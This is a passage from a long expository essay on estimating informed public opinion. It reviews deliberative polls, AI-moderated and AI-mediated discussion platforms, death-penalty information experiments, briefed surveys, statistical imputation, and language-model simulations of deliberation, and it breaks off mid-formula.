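Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next proposal. The group moves on if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, vote in favour. The software also moves the group on once it has used 120% of the time set aside for a proposal. A language model estimates whether remarks are abusive and alerts human supervisors, who can silence or remove a participant.

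No moderator can favour a side under this system, but its rules can still favour some participants. Forty-five seconds suits a fluent speaker better than someone who needs time to find her words. The queue gives everyone the same access to the microphone, but not the same amount of speaking time. According to Gelauff and colleagues, people who tested early versions preferred the queue to a slightly more equal system that adjusted the order of speakers less visibly. The vote to move on also gives the majority a power that a careful moderator would use sparingly. In a group of 12 where only three people respond, two can close the queue. Anyone already in it still gets to speak, but a supporter of the minority view who has not yet joined no longer can. The software draws its suggestions from the briefing, so any slant in the briefing can enter the discussion again.

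### Trials in Finland and Nepal

The platform's developers had some early evidence that it could replace moderators. In *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) found that the platform's users were about as satisfied as participants at comparable in-person events. But the study compared separate events, and participants can be satisfied even if they were steered.

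The Finnish trial mentioned earlier, by Grönlund and colleagues (2024), was a much better test. They recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 and assigned them at random to the platform, human-moderated groups in person, or human-moderated groups on Zoom. Groups of about ten discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel taxes. All the groups received the same briefing and could question experts. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, written for one of the organizations behind the event, Lovio reports that support for legalizing cannabis and for a trial of permitting drug use rose in all three settings, while support for easing the tax on fuel and lifting the duty on diesel fell.

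The comparison between Zoom and the platform is the most relevant, because both groups met online and the main difference was the moderator. The similar results suggest that Finnish moderators, taken together, did not push opinion in any particular direction, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest push. If the three settings had equal numbers, each had about 224 people. With groups of ten and the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the margin of error on a difference between two settings is about 11 percentage points, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's first answers. The trial could therefore have missed a difference of five points. Individual moderators could also have influenced their own groups in opposite directions without changing the average.

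Reul and colleagues (2026) ran the audio-only trial on agricultural policy in Nepal, where poor connections were more of a problem. The 268 people assigned to the platform met for one 90-minute session. The results, which Gelauff and colleagues summarize, were mostly similar, but they call for some caution because the Nepal report has not yet been peer reviewed and Gelauff, who co-wrote it, helped build the platform.

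Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a 2025 British trial that kept the human facilitators and changed only the setting. Nesta, a research foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services, half of them online. Attitudes moved by a similar amount in both settings, although people enjoyed meeting in person slightly more. Nesta has an interest in this result because it offers its online platform to organizations that commission such events, but the Finnish comparison of in-person and Zoom meetings also supports it.

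### AI that joins in

The Stanford software mostly manages turns and time, and any arguments it suggests come from a checked list. Other researchers have given AI a larger part. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which groups of four or five talked for ten minutes. Some groups included a bot that asked whether they had considered a particular argument. The researchers presented the bot as an ordinary participant, a moderator, an AI participant or an AI moderator. It widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI.

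A wider range of arguments is useful, since a group can't weigh an argument that nobody makes, but the range may still be unbalanced. If the bot's list contains six good arguments for the congestion charge and two weak ones against, the bot will act much like Spada and Vreeland's partisan moderators. Labelling it as an AI doesn't solve this problem, because the label doesn't show who wrote the list.

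AI can also take over the summing up. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that people with different opinions could all endorse. Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election. Participants then see the leading statements, rank them and criticize the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new versions, which they also rank. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

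Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and they were less divided on the issues afterwards. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reassess the system, which several of them had helped to build. They note that its first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the versions it wrote after the criticisms gave too much weight to the minority. That may be useful for a mediator, who has to find words that dissenters can accept, but it is an error in an estimate of what the group thinks.

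A more basic reason not to treat such a statement as an informed verdict is that people can endorse it while still disagreeing about the policy. Five people who disagree about a congestion charge might all endorse a statement that the city should cut traffic without hurting low-paid workers. The statement reflects the views of all five, but it leaves open whether the city should have the charge. It resembles the recommendation of a citizens' assembly more than the average of people's private answers. To estimate V, researchers would still have to ask each person about the charge before and afterwards.

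The participants also never talk to one another. This spares them the awkwardness of disagreeing face to face, but they learn what the others think mainly through statements the machine writes, so any slant in those statements could influence the whole group. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the 2024 study and found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. They still consider fairness an open problem, partly because language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or are less articulate. They propose letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions.

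The main attraction of AI mediation is scale, since no human mediator could read a thousand opinions and write a fair statement in minutes. But the result would be hard to check. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement meant to please so many people would be bland, or based on opinions that nobody had expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages, so that people can inspect every step. This would make invented opinions easier to catch, but it could also hide real ones. If three people at every table oppose a proposed charge and each table's statement omits their view, the views of 300 opponents are lost at the first stage, and people who read only the later statements won't know about them. Tessler and colleagues also discuss AI assistants that help people think an issue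 through before they meet.

### Checks an organizer can run

Organizers who use human moderators should assign them to groups at random, and give each moderator at least two groups. Otherwise, a moderator may seem influential only because she always gets the evening sessions, which attract a different kind of participant. With random assignment, the organizers can measure each group's average change of opinion and split it into parts:

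change in group k under moderator j = overall change + m_j + g_jk,

where m_j is what moderator j's groups have in common and g_jk is whatever is peculiar to one group, including chance. The share of the variation that lies between moderators is then

Var(m) / [Var(m) + Var(g)].

If moderators make no difference, they account for none of the variation between groups, and two groups with the same moderator are no more alike than any other two. In a poll with 40 groups and 20 moderators, the organizers can estimate the moderators' share of the variation from the correlation between each moderator's two groups. They can then shuffle the moderators' names among the groups a few thousand times to see how large a correlation arises by chance. With only 20 pairs, chance alone will often produce a correlation of 0.2 or more, and even a share of a third, about what Humphreys and colleagues found in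 São Tomé, could be due to chance. Organizers who run many polls should therefore combine their results.

This check can't detect a lean that all the moderators share. If the organizers recruit every moderator from environmental charities, all the groups may drift towards the congestion charge together, and the share will still be close to zero. Spada and Vreeland recommend asking about moderators' preferences before the event and suggest pairing moderators with opposing views when they have a strong stake in the outcome. Organizers could also follow the Finnish example and run some groups, chosen at random, without a moderator. If those groups moved just as far in the same direction, a shared lean among the moderators would be unlikely to explain the shift.

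Auditors who don't know the moderators' opinions can use recordings to check how long each side spoke, whom the moderator called on or cut short, and which arguments from the briefing never came up. The Stanford platform already stores a transcript with the time of every turn. It also skips some of its prompts at random, so that the developers can measure whether prompts get people talking. Organizers could use the same method to find out whether a prompt containing an argument moves the recipient's opinion towards that argument. Language models can help code transcripts faster, but Gelauff and colleagues describe one such measure, of the quality of contributions, as somewhat noisy, so people should check a sample by hand. Auditors of in-person meetings also need video, because a transcript would not have shown the Yale moderators nodding and shaking their heads.

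## Estimating informed opinion without a discussion

Checks like these make an expensive event more expensive, and some researchers do without the event. They inform people during an ordinary survey, use existing survey data to predict what better-informed people would say, or, most recently, have language models simulate the deliberation. Without a moderator or other participants, no one can pressure people to agree. But people also can't learn from one another, and each method has its own problems.

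### Justice Marshall's prediction

The best-known claim about what an informed public would think came from Justice Thurgood Marshall in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against the death penalty as the states then applied it. The dissenting judges pointed out that most Americans told pollsters they supported the penalty. Marshall, who voted with the majority, answered that the court should consider what people would think in the light of all the information available. He argued that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were fully informed. He thought people who supported it purely as retribution would probably not change their minds. Social scientists call these claims the *Marshall hypothesis*.

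Marshall used what an informed public would think as a constitutional standard, and he gave it more weight than the opinions people actually held. Thirty-five states had passed new death penalty laws by 1976, when the Court upheld the penalty in *Gregg v. Georgia*. Marshall dissented. He granted that the new laws were significant evidence of what Americans found acceptable, but denied that they were conclusive, because the public still lacked the facts it needed. He wrote that a recent experiment had confirmed that an informed public would think differently.

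In the experiment, reported in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, Vidmar and Sarat (1976) surveyed 181 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned them essays to read. The essays on the death penalty covered deterrence, reoffending by released murderers, how courts had applied the penalty, and what an execution does to body and mind. A control group read about something else. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, reviews this study and nine later ones. She reports that support fell after people read the essays, but that most of the declines were not statistically significant. People who scored high on a scale of retributive attitudes were less likely to change. "Confirmed" was too strong a word for Vidmar and Sarat's result, which came from a single town.

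A larger difficulty is that everything Marshall wanted "informed" citizens to know counts against the death penalty. He wanted them to know that nobody had proved it deters murder, that courts rarely impose it, that it costs more than life imprisonment, that it falls disproportionately on minorities and the poor, that released murderers tend to become model citizens, and that the state may execute an innocent person. A briefing for a deliberative poll would also have to make the best case for the penalty. In Manchester, where participants had a balanced briefing on crime, average support for the death penalty was the same after the weekend as before.

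At least one item was also in dispute. In 1975, the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each additional execution might have saved eight lives. Marshall replied that the effect disappeared when analysts left out the last five years of Ehrlich's data, which is a good reason to distrust the estimate. Still, an essay that presented the question as settled in 1976 would have taken a side in an ongoing dispute. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery, 2010) used a test that did not assume one objective set of facts and paid as much attention to the penalty's opponents as to its supporters.

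The exception for retribution also creates a problem. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, argues that public support is associated with the beliefs that some crimes deserve death and that executions deter. Evidence can undermine the second belief, but someone who holds the first can accept everything on Marshall's list and still support the penalty. Marshall thought retribution for its own sake was an illegitimate ground for punishment, so he could disregard such people as a matter of law. A researcher who wants to estimate V can't do this, because someone who knows the facts and still thinks that murderers deserve to die has given an informed verdict. Excluding him would be the circularity that Rawls wanted to avoid.

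### Longer courses and shorter texts

Nobody becomes fully informed by reading a short essay, so the American criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues studied students who took a whole course on the death penalty. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, report at least qualified support for all of Marshall's claims. But the changes in opinion may not have lasted. Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, sent questionnaires to 120 students two to three years after a month-long course that included a textbook, lectures, videos, a guest speaker and discussion. Among the 88% who replied, opinions about the penalty in the abstract had changed significantly by the end of the course, then returned to near their starting point. Opinions about being personally involved had not changed significantly at any stage. The students also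 rated 11 reasons for holding an opinion. Their agreement with seven of these changed during the course and then changed back, and only two showed a lasting change.

The opinions and most of the reasons behind them reverted together, as we would expect if the students had forgotten what they learned. However, Cox notes that in several of Bohm's studies the instructor told the class at the start that he opposed the death penalty. He presented both sides and argued against whatever view a student expressed, but a student who wanted a good grade might still have leaned toward his view, and would no longer have had that incentive when a follow-up questionnaire arrived. The students had also chosen the course, so comparing them with students on other courses doesn't isolate the effect of what they learned.

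In another of Bohm's studies, 109 students had to state their position in front of the class at the start of each session, and support for the penalty did not fall as Marshall predicted. People may find it harder to change an opinion they have announced, which is a reason for organizers of deliberative polls to collect answers in private. But Bohm did not randomly assign students to answer in public or in private, so the comparison is only suggestive.

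Cox ran an experiment to find out which facts change opinions about the death penalty. She randomly assigned 362 undergraduates to read about wrongful convictions, racial discrimination, discrimination against poor defendants, the lack of a deterrent effect, cost, or all five, or to join a control group. Opinions changed significantly only among students who read about poor defendants or about cost. But the amount of change did not differ significantly from one text to another, so the experiment doesn't show that cost matters more to people than the execution of innocents. With about 50 students in each condition, one group's change can easily reach statistical significance while another's narrowly misses it. Students who read all five texts, including the two that seemed to work, did not change their opinions significantly either.

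By contrast, an earlier experiment with 730 students, by Lambert and Clarke (2001), found a significant fall in support only among those who read about the danger of executing an innocent person. After half a century of research, it is known that information can modestly lower support for the death penalty, but researchers have not established which information has this effect.

Information experiments are easier to defend when an opinion depends on a few facts that nobody seriously disputes and many people get wrong. If residents think that a congestion charge will cost £40 a day when the real figure is £4, researchers can tell a random half of them the truth and see how far support rises. Even then, many people may not change their minds. *Before and After* (Duffy and Cole, 2005) describes a British survey in which the polling company MORI asked for people's opinions on subjects such as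 the National Health Service, gave them a short factual quiz, and then told them the right answers. About a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their view. MORI asked people directly whether the facts had changed their minds, so some may have said yes to seem reasonable and others no to seem consistent. Comparing randomly chosen groups avoids this problem, because nobody has to report a change.

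### Briefing people inside a survey

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs surveys that come closer to a deliberative poll without bringing anyone together. It explains a proposal, usually one before Congress, and shows respondents arguments for and against it before asking for their recommendation. Respondents therefore see the opposing case, which Marshall's list would have left out. But they can't ask questions about it, and nobody can tell whether they read it carefully.

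In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 80% favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Respondents also supported a government test for new AI programs that make important decisions, such as those in hiring or health insurance (78%), and compulsory labels for deepfakes (86%). In May and June, the program surveyed another 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Support for the agency ranged from 75% to 83%.

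These figures suggest that people still support the proposals after reading the arguments against them, which an ordinary poll can't show. They don't show that the briefing produced the support or increased agreement between the parties. The organizers chose these policies because earlier surveys had consistently found majorities for them in both parties, so agreement was expected. Respondents also gave no opinion before the briefing, and the published results include no unbriefed group for comparison.

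The organizers could easily add such a group by randomly choosing half of the respondents to answer without a briefing. With 1,250 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points. Because everyone answers only once, panel conditioning can't affect the result. The organizers could also divide the briefed half again and give each part a briefing written by a different team, as in the test described earlier, for little more than the cost of writing the second text. Because respondents never meet, the analysis doesn't have to allow for group members' influence on one another.

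The sample is a weaker point. Respondents came from commercial panels that people sign up for, and 7.6% of those invited to the national survey responded. The organizers weighted the answers by age, education, income, party and other characteristics. Weighting raised the margin of error from 2 points, the usual figure for 2,509 people, to 2.9, about what 1,100 unweighted interviews would give. People who answer surveys for small rewards may still favor new federal agencies more than other people do, but the majorities are large enough that a fair amount of such bias would not reverse them.

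A briefed survey is a reasonable substitute for a deliberative poll when the proposal is specific, the main arguments are well known, and the organizers need results for many places at once. Holding 39 deliberative polls before an election, for example, would not be feasible. A briefed survey is a poor substitute when people need to hear how a policy would affect someone in a different position, or want to question an expert about a claim in the briefing.

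### Predicting informed opinion from an ordinary survey

Analysts who impute informed opinion don't have to inform anyone. As described earlier, they use a survey that measured political knowledge to predict what each respondent would think with the knowledge of the best informed. The regression behind the predictions includes *interactions* between knowledge and characteristics such as age, income and party, which let knowledge have a different effect in different groups. If f is the fitted regression, with knowledge scored from 0 to 1, and X_i stands for the characteristics of person *i*, the imputed informed opinion of N people is the average prediction with everyone's knowledge set to 1:

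V̂ = [f(1, X_1) + f(1, X_2) + … + f(1, X_N)] / N.

Suppose a survey on the congestion charge divides the public into people who drive to work in the city centre and everyone else, and classifies each respondent as informed or uninformed. The figures below are invented.

| | Share of public | Informed | Support among informed | Support among the rest | Observed support | Imputed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
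| Group 1: everyone else | 70% | 20% | 70% | 45% | 50% | 70% |
| Group 2: drivers | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 30% |

Observed support is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 34%, or about 45%. To impute informed opinion, the analyst gives everyone in each group the support level of its informed members, which yields 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. As a regression, with K = 1 for informed people and D = 1 for drivers, the same figures are

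support = 45 + 25K − 5D − 35(K × D).

Knowledge raises support by 25 points among people who don't drive to the centre and lowers it by 10 among those who do. The last term, the interaction, captures this difference. An analyst who left it out would estimate a single effect of about 11 points for everybody and arrive at 53% support.

Polling only the informed people would be simpler, but it gives about 48% because it overrepresents drivers, who have more reason to read about the charge. Drivers make up 56% of the informed but only 30% of the public. Imputation corrects for this imbalance, which is its main advantage over polling the best informed.

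The method suits questions about the past, when it is too late to brief people. Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied it to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He found that neither simple cues nor the cancelling out of individual mistakes fully made up for what voters didn't know. A voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from the estimate for the same voter if fully informed. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Althaus (1998) made similar estimates for policy questions in the American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. He found that the public could look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it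 would if everyone were well informed.

Both results depend on how the analyst measures knowledge. Bartels used interviewers' five-level ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed. An interviewer may mistake a good vocabulary for knowledge. Quizzes are more objective, but they usually test general political facts, such as which party controls the legislature. Someone who knows those facts may still not know how a congestion charge affects traffic.

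### What knowledge brings with it

The main objection to imputation is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways the survey didn't record. In the example, the people in group 1 who have read up on the charge may be mostly cyclists who wanted fewer cars before they read anything. The survey didn't ask about cycling, so the regression attributes their extra support to the facts they learned. If half of the gap between informed and uninformed people in each group comes from such differences, informed support for the charge is about 52%. If all of it does, informing everyone would leave support at 45%. The survey data are equally consistent with 45%, 52% and 58%. The true figure could also be above 58%, if the people who read most about the charge tend to have unrecorded reasons to oppose it.

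Adding more characteristics to the regression helps until some groups have too few well-informed members. A survey of 1,000 people might include 40 who are young and left school early, of whom two have the top knowledge score. The prediction for the other 38 depends either on those two people or on the assumption that knowledge affects this group much as it affects others.

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared estimates from imputation with those from a deliberative poll of the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual preferences and that, although many of these effects cancel out, overall opinion would still shift substantially on a significant minority of issues.

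Sturgis takes the similarity as some support for both methods, and it is the best evidence that imputation captures something about what people would think if they were informed. The methods have different weaknesses. For example, an unrecorded liking for bicycles would bias the imputation, but not the comparison of one person's answers before and after a deliberative weekend. However, if overall opinion hardly moves on most issues, the two methods can agree on those issues just because both find little change. Agreement on the minority of issues where opinion shifts a lot would be stronger evidence.

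Imputation therefore works best as a first step. A city that already has survey data could use it to find, say, the three questions out of thirty on which more knowledge might change the result, and then spend its money on a deliberative poll about those. Imputation alone does not justify announcing that 58% of residents would support the charge if they understood it.

This method also cannot predict what the man from the first section would think. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, does not object in principle to extending the method from politics to private choices, such as those about health care, but he urges caution. He argues that voters all have to live with the same policy, so it is enough to know how knowledge would change the distribution of preferences. But even if the average consumer would buy something different after learning more,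 many would not change however much they knew, and some would change in the opposite direction. The regression may be treating a person's own preferences as error. In the example, three in ten informed drivers favour the charge, though most oppose it.

### Asking AI agents to deliberate

Simulating the discussion with language models seems to avoid all these limits. A researcher can tell a model to answer as a 62-year-old farmer from a particular province, create hundreds of such *personas* to match a census, and have them debate. Like a deliberative poll, this has a sample, a discussion and a final survey, but it takes only an afternoon. It would be a useful estimate of V only if the personas started with the opinions of the people they represent and changed them as those people would.

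*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, September 2026) tested both requirements on six language models. The researchers first asked 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, to choose between two positions on each of eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. Several thousand Koreans had answered questions on the same issues in two national surveys.

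With the model the researchers used most, the personas' answers differed from those of the corresponding demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. The answers were also far too uniform. On one question about helping parents balance work and family, all the personas chose flexible working hours over higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people. When the researchers used the original questionnaire, which asks for a first and second choice from a longer list, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

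The personas also got the differences between groups wrong, which is harder to correct than a uniform shift. The researchers made 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether women favoured a position more than men did. The personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51, with ten ties, which is no better than chance. None of the six models got the direction right in most of the comparisons. Giving the personas longer life stories brought their answers no closer to the surveys than giving them four basic demographic facts.

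Jang and colleagues then put the agents into groups of six, usually three on each side, for three rounds of debate. The transcripts looked good, with agents answering one another's points more often as the debate went on and most giving reasons for both sides. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed their position. The researchers also ran a version in which each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, and the groups ended with nearly the same split. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per group.

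A lively transcript is therefore no evidence that the agents persuaded one another. The simulation could still be useful, since people also change their minds without discussion, as the Australian jurors did while they were still taking in information, and a forecast can be right even if the process behind it is wrong. But on six of the seven questions in this part of the study, groups finished close together whether they started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split, and they finished on the side that most personas had favoured in the initial survey. Such a result would mostly reflect the model's own tendency rather than the public's informed opinion.

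In 2017, a South Korean government committee held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues simulated this poll and compared the results with the real ones. They built 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real respondent to the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

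| Stage | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Assuming that the first survey's result would not change would have missed the final figure by two points, while the most accurate simulation missed it by ten. This comparison slightly favors the no-change assumption, because the panel's overall division happened to move very little, and the same assumption would have done badly in Dallas. Still, a method that costs less than a survey should at least be more accurate than assuming that deliberation changes nothing.

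When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly stated what the panel had recommended. The researchers gave the plant a fictional name to keep this information from affecting the agents, but that brought no model more than two points closer to the panel. Telling each agent its respondent's real initial answer brought the final results closer, but mostly because the agents took the side given in that answer.

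Another experiment helps explain why the debates had so little effect. The researchers gave agents an argument against their position and varied only who had supposedly made it. When they labelled it as the agent's own previous remark, 81 to 93% of agents switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. People in a discussion group may discount one another's arguments too, but they would hardly switch sides so readily because someone attributed a contrary remark to them.

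The study has limits. The real participants had three days with experts and moderators, whereas the agents had short summaries and three turns each. The researchers based each agent on only five facts about a person and switched off the models' extended reasoning. The real poll was also a single event in one country. A better simulation may yet pass such a test, but anyone who proposes to use one has to show that it matches the results of real deliberative polls. A simulation that succeeds on reactors would still need testing on other topics, such as immigration.

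Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions*, propose three checks to run first, which need little or no new survey data. If a model simulates men and women separately, its answers for an average person should fall between the two. Its answers should stay much the same after a minor update. It should also show differences between groups where experts expect them and nowhere else. None of the models they tested, which were older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, passed all three. One model's ratings of how harmful various claims were changed significantly between updates, even for claims as uncontroversial as "A circle is round". Failing these checks is a reason to stop, but passing them would not show that a simulation is accurate.

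For now, simulated deliberation is not a defensible estimate of informed opinion. Jang and colleagues suggest using it to find arguments instead, since their agents produced varied reasons on both sides even when their opinions were wrong. This could help a briefing committee notice what all its members have overlooked, which is hard for it to do by itself. Before a poll on the congestion charge, the organizers could run a few dozen simulated debates, list every argument missing from the draft briefing, and give the list to both sides of the committee. Jang and colleagues did not test how well this works, because their surveys recorded opinions but not the reasons for them. The list might omit the problems of a cleaner who starts work before the first bus, so the organizers should also ask some cleaners.

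## Whether a deliberated opinion is a better-founded one

If a briefing committee overlooks an argument, the omission matters only if participants change their minds because of arguments. A deliberative poll with a good control group can show that the event changed opinions, but the change could have come from a charming expert or a wish to fit in. If a woman arrives opposed to a congestion charge and leaves in favour, her new opinion is better founded than her old one if she changed her mind because she learned that the charge would cost her £4 a day and not £40, but not if she did so because she noticed over dinner that everyone she liked supported it.

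Researchers can't directly observe why a participant changed her mind, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If reasons changed people's minds, those who learned more should usually have changed more, and a well-supported argument should have moved listeners more than a bare assertion, however many people in the room agreed with it. Participants' opinions of a policy should also fit their beliefs about its effects, and a second panel that heard the same reasons should reach similar opinions.

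### Five explanations of a European poll

In May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compares their opinions in April and August with those of 729 controls. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' average support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the controls' went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants also became more willing to put fighting climate change ahead of economic growth, and more favorable to the European Union itself, although it was not one of the two topics.

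One of the five explanations Sanders tested was that the participants differed from the controls. When he reweighted the participants to match the controls on gender, education and interest in politics, the effect on immigration opinions rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 points. This rules out those three differences as the explanation, but he concedes that he could not test directly whether people who attend are more willing to change their minds.

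For the other four explanations, he compared participants with one another:

- **Knowledge:** people whose scores rose most on a six-question quiz should have changed most.
- **Discussion quality:** opinions should have changed more in groups whose members rated their discussions highly.
- **Conformity:** people who started above their group's average should have come down, and those below it should have gone up.
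- **Other actors:** people who found the experts, politicians, documents or informal conversations most useful should have changed most.

Sanders tested five explanations for the shift in opinion across eight attitudes. Only four effects were statistically significant, and one of those went in the wrong direction. He counts 72 possible effects, although his tables list 64. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant effects. He concludes that none of the five explanations accounts for the shift.

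Reasons may still have had an effect, because comparing participants with one another can only detect causes that affected some of them more than others. If a climate scientist's argument convinced everyone equally, they might all have moved by half a point, and comparing them would not show why. The measures were also rough. The quiz included general questions about EU institutions, for example, and the project could afford to code recordings of only seven of the 25 discussion groups. Still, the knowledge result is hard to reconcile with Fishkin and Luskin's earlier finding that the best-informed participants accounted for much of the change. Sanders also tried their way of measuring knowledge, and the result barely changed.

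He suggests another explanation, which would be just as hard to detect. Deliberative polls tend to have liberal-minded academic organizers, he writes, and participants may pick up their outlook however hard the organizers try to be neutral. That influence would reach everyone at the event, and it would fit the unplanned shift towards the European Union. Three days of pleasant company with people from other European countries would fit that shift too.

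### Do opinions change in the way that theorists require?

In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo argues that the case for deliberation depends on how it changes opinions. If people changed their minds because of social power or conformity, deliberation could make politics worse. He turned the claims of deliberative theorists into twelve predictions and tested them in 1995 on 270 students at six Midwestern universities. The students, who lived together in mixed residential communities, formed 54 groups of five. Each group met without a moderator, discussed affirmative action, gay people's service in the military and a flat income tax, and reached a decision on each issue. The students also gave their own opinions about five weeks before and about five weeks after the discussion.

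One prediction was that ideology would matter less after discussion, because people would stop asking what they wanted and start asking what the group should do. This happened on affirmative action. The probability of choosing a given answer differed between the most liberal and most conservative students by an average of 34 percentage points before the discussion and nine points afterwards. Dislike of black people also predicted opinions less well, mainly because hostile students had moved towards the others. On military service, many black students dropped their opposition after someone compared the ban with racial segregation in the army, which President Truman had ended.

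Theorists would also want influence to depend more on respect for people's opinions than on friendship. On two of the three issues, students' later opinions were closer to those of group members they respected, while friendship, trust and frequent contact made no significant difference. Discussion of the flat tax went worse, as few students knew enough to discuss it and more than a third of the groups confused a flatter tax with a simpler one. Students with dominant personalities had more influence on this issue, and students from racial minorities had less.

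Neblo concludes that his results support deliberative theory, provided people have enough information, and he knows of no other single theory that explains all of them. But each main result has a rival explanation. Ideology and race would also predict opinions less well if students had just followed their group. Students' opinions were linked to those of the members they respected, but he measured both at the same time, after the discussion, so a third person could have persuaded them both. He also had no randomly assigned control group.

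Researchers also disagree about what would count as improvement. If deliberation works by giving people information, a conservative student should get better at recognizing which policy fits her conservative principles, and ideology should predict opinions more strongly. Neblo instead counts it as a success when ideology predicts them less strongly. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether a better-founded opinion is one that fits a person's existing principles or one that takes more account of other people's.

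### What people said in 116 groups

Transcripts can show what people heard before they changed their minds. Goyal and colleagues analysed a 2021 event on Stanford's online platform, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and electing the president by national popular vote. Language models scored each of 6,232 statements from 116 groups for support for the proposal, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), and for novelty and justification, each from 1 to 5. The researchers related each group's average ratings to its average change of opinion, allowing for its starting opinion, the proposal and the length of the discussion.

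The support that people voiced in the room predicted the shift well, and more strongly where they justified their statements better. Leaving out the other terms, the fitted relationship is

change in average opinion = (1.60 + 0.47J) × S,

where S is the group's voiced support and J its level of justification, both measured from the average for all groups. If S is half a point above average, the model predicts a rise of 0.8 points on the 0 to 10 opinion scale. With J one point above average as well, the predicted rise is about 1.0, and with J one point below, it is about 0.6. Novelty had no significant effect of this kind.

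The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect. The briefing, which participants saw after the first survey, could have won several of them over. They would then have spoken in favour of the proposal and reported more support for it, even if the discussion changed no one's mind. The researchers therefore separately examined people who said nothing about a proposal, who made up 28% of participants on average. Their opinions also moved with the support voiced around them, by 1.19 points for each point of S. This makes it more likely that the discussion influenced them, but not that arguments did. A silent listener who hears four people support a wealth tax may find their case convincing, or may just not want to be the only one who disagrees.

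The result for justification favours persuasion, since someone who only wants to conform can follow the majority and ignore the reasons. However, the models scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so an anecdote about an unusual case would score higher than a sound argument without an example. Goyal and colleagues mention a more direct earlier study by Gerber and colleagues (2014), which found that statements backed by reasons changed opinions more in 13 groups from the 2009 European poll. The lack of an effect for novelty is harder to interpret, because people may have responded to repetition, or the briefing may already have contained the best arguments.

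An experiment could separate persuasion from conformity. Organizers could show some randomly chosen groups another group's arguments without revealing how many people agreed, and show other groups only how many agreed. If opinion shifted as much in the groups that saw only the numbers as in those that saw the arguments, the organizers would have little basis for calling the shift reasoned.

### Two measures of coherence

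Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) examine the opinions people end up with. In *How Deliberation Happens*, they argue that people who have reasoned well together can still disagree, but how far they disagree about a policy should match how far they disagree about the considerations behind it. For instance, two people who differ over nuclear power should differ to a similar degree over its risks and those of climate change.

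Their *Deliberative Reason Index* measures this match. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few policy options. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the statements (r) and between their rankings of the options (q). In the form that *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between r and q:

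DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ|r − q|,

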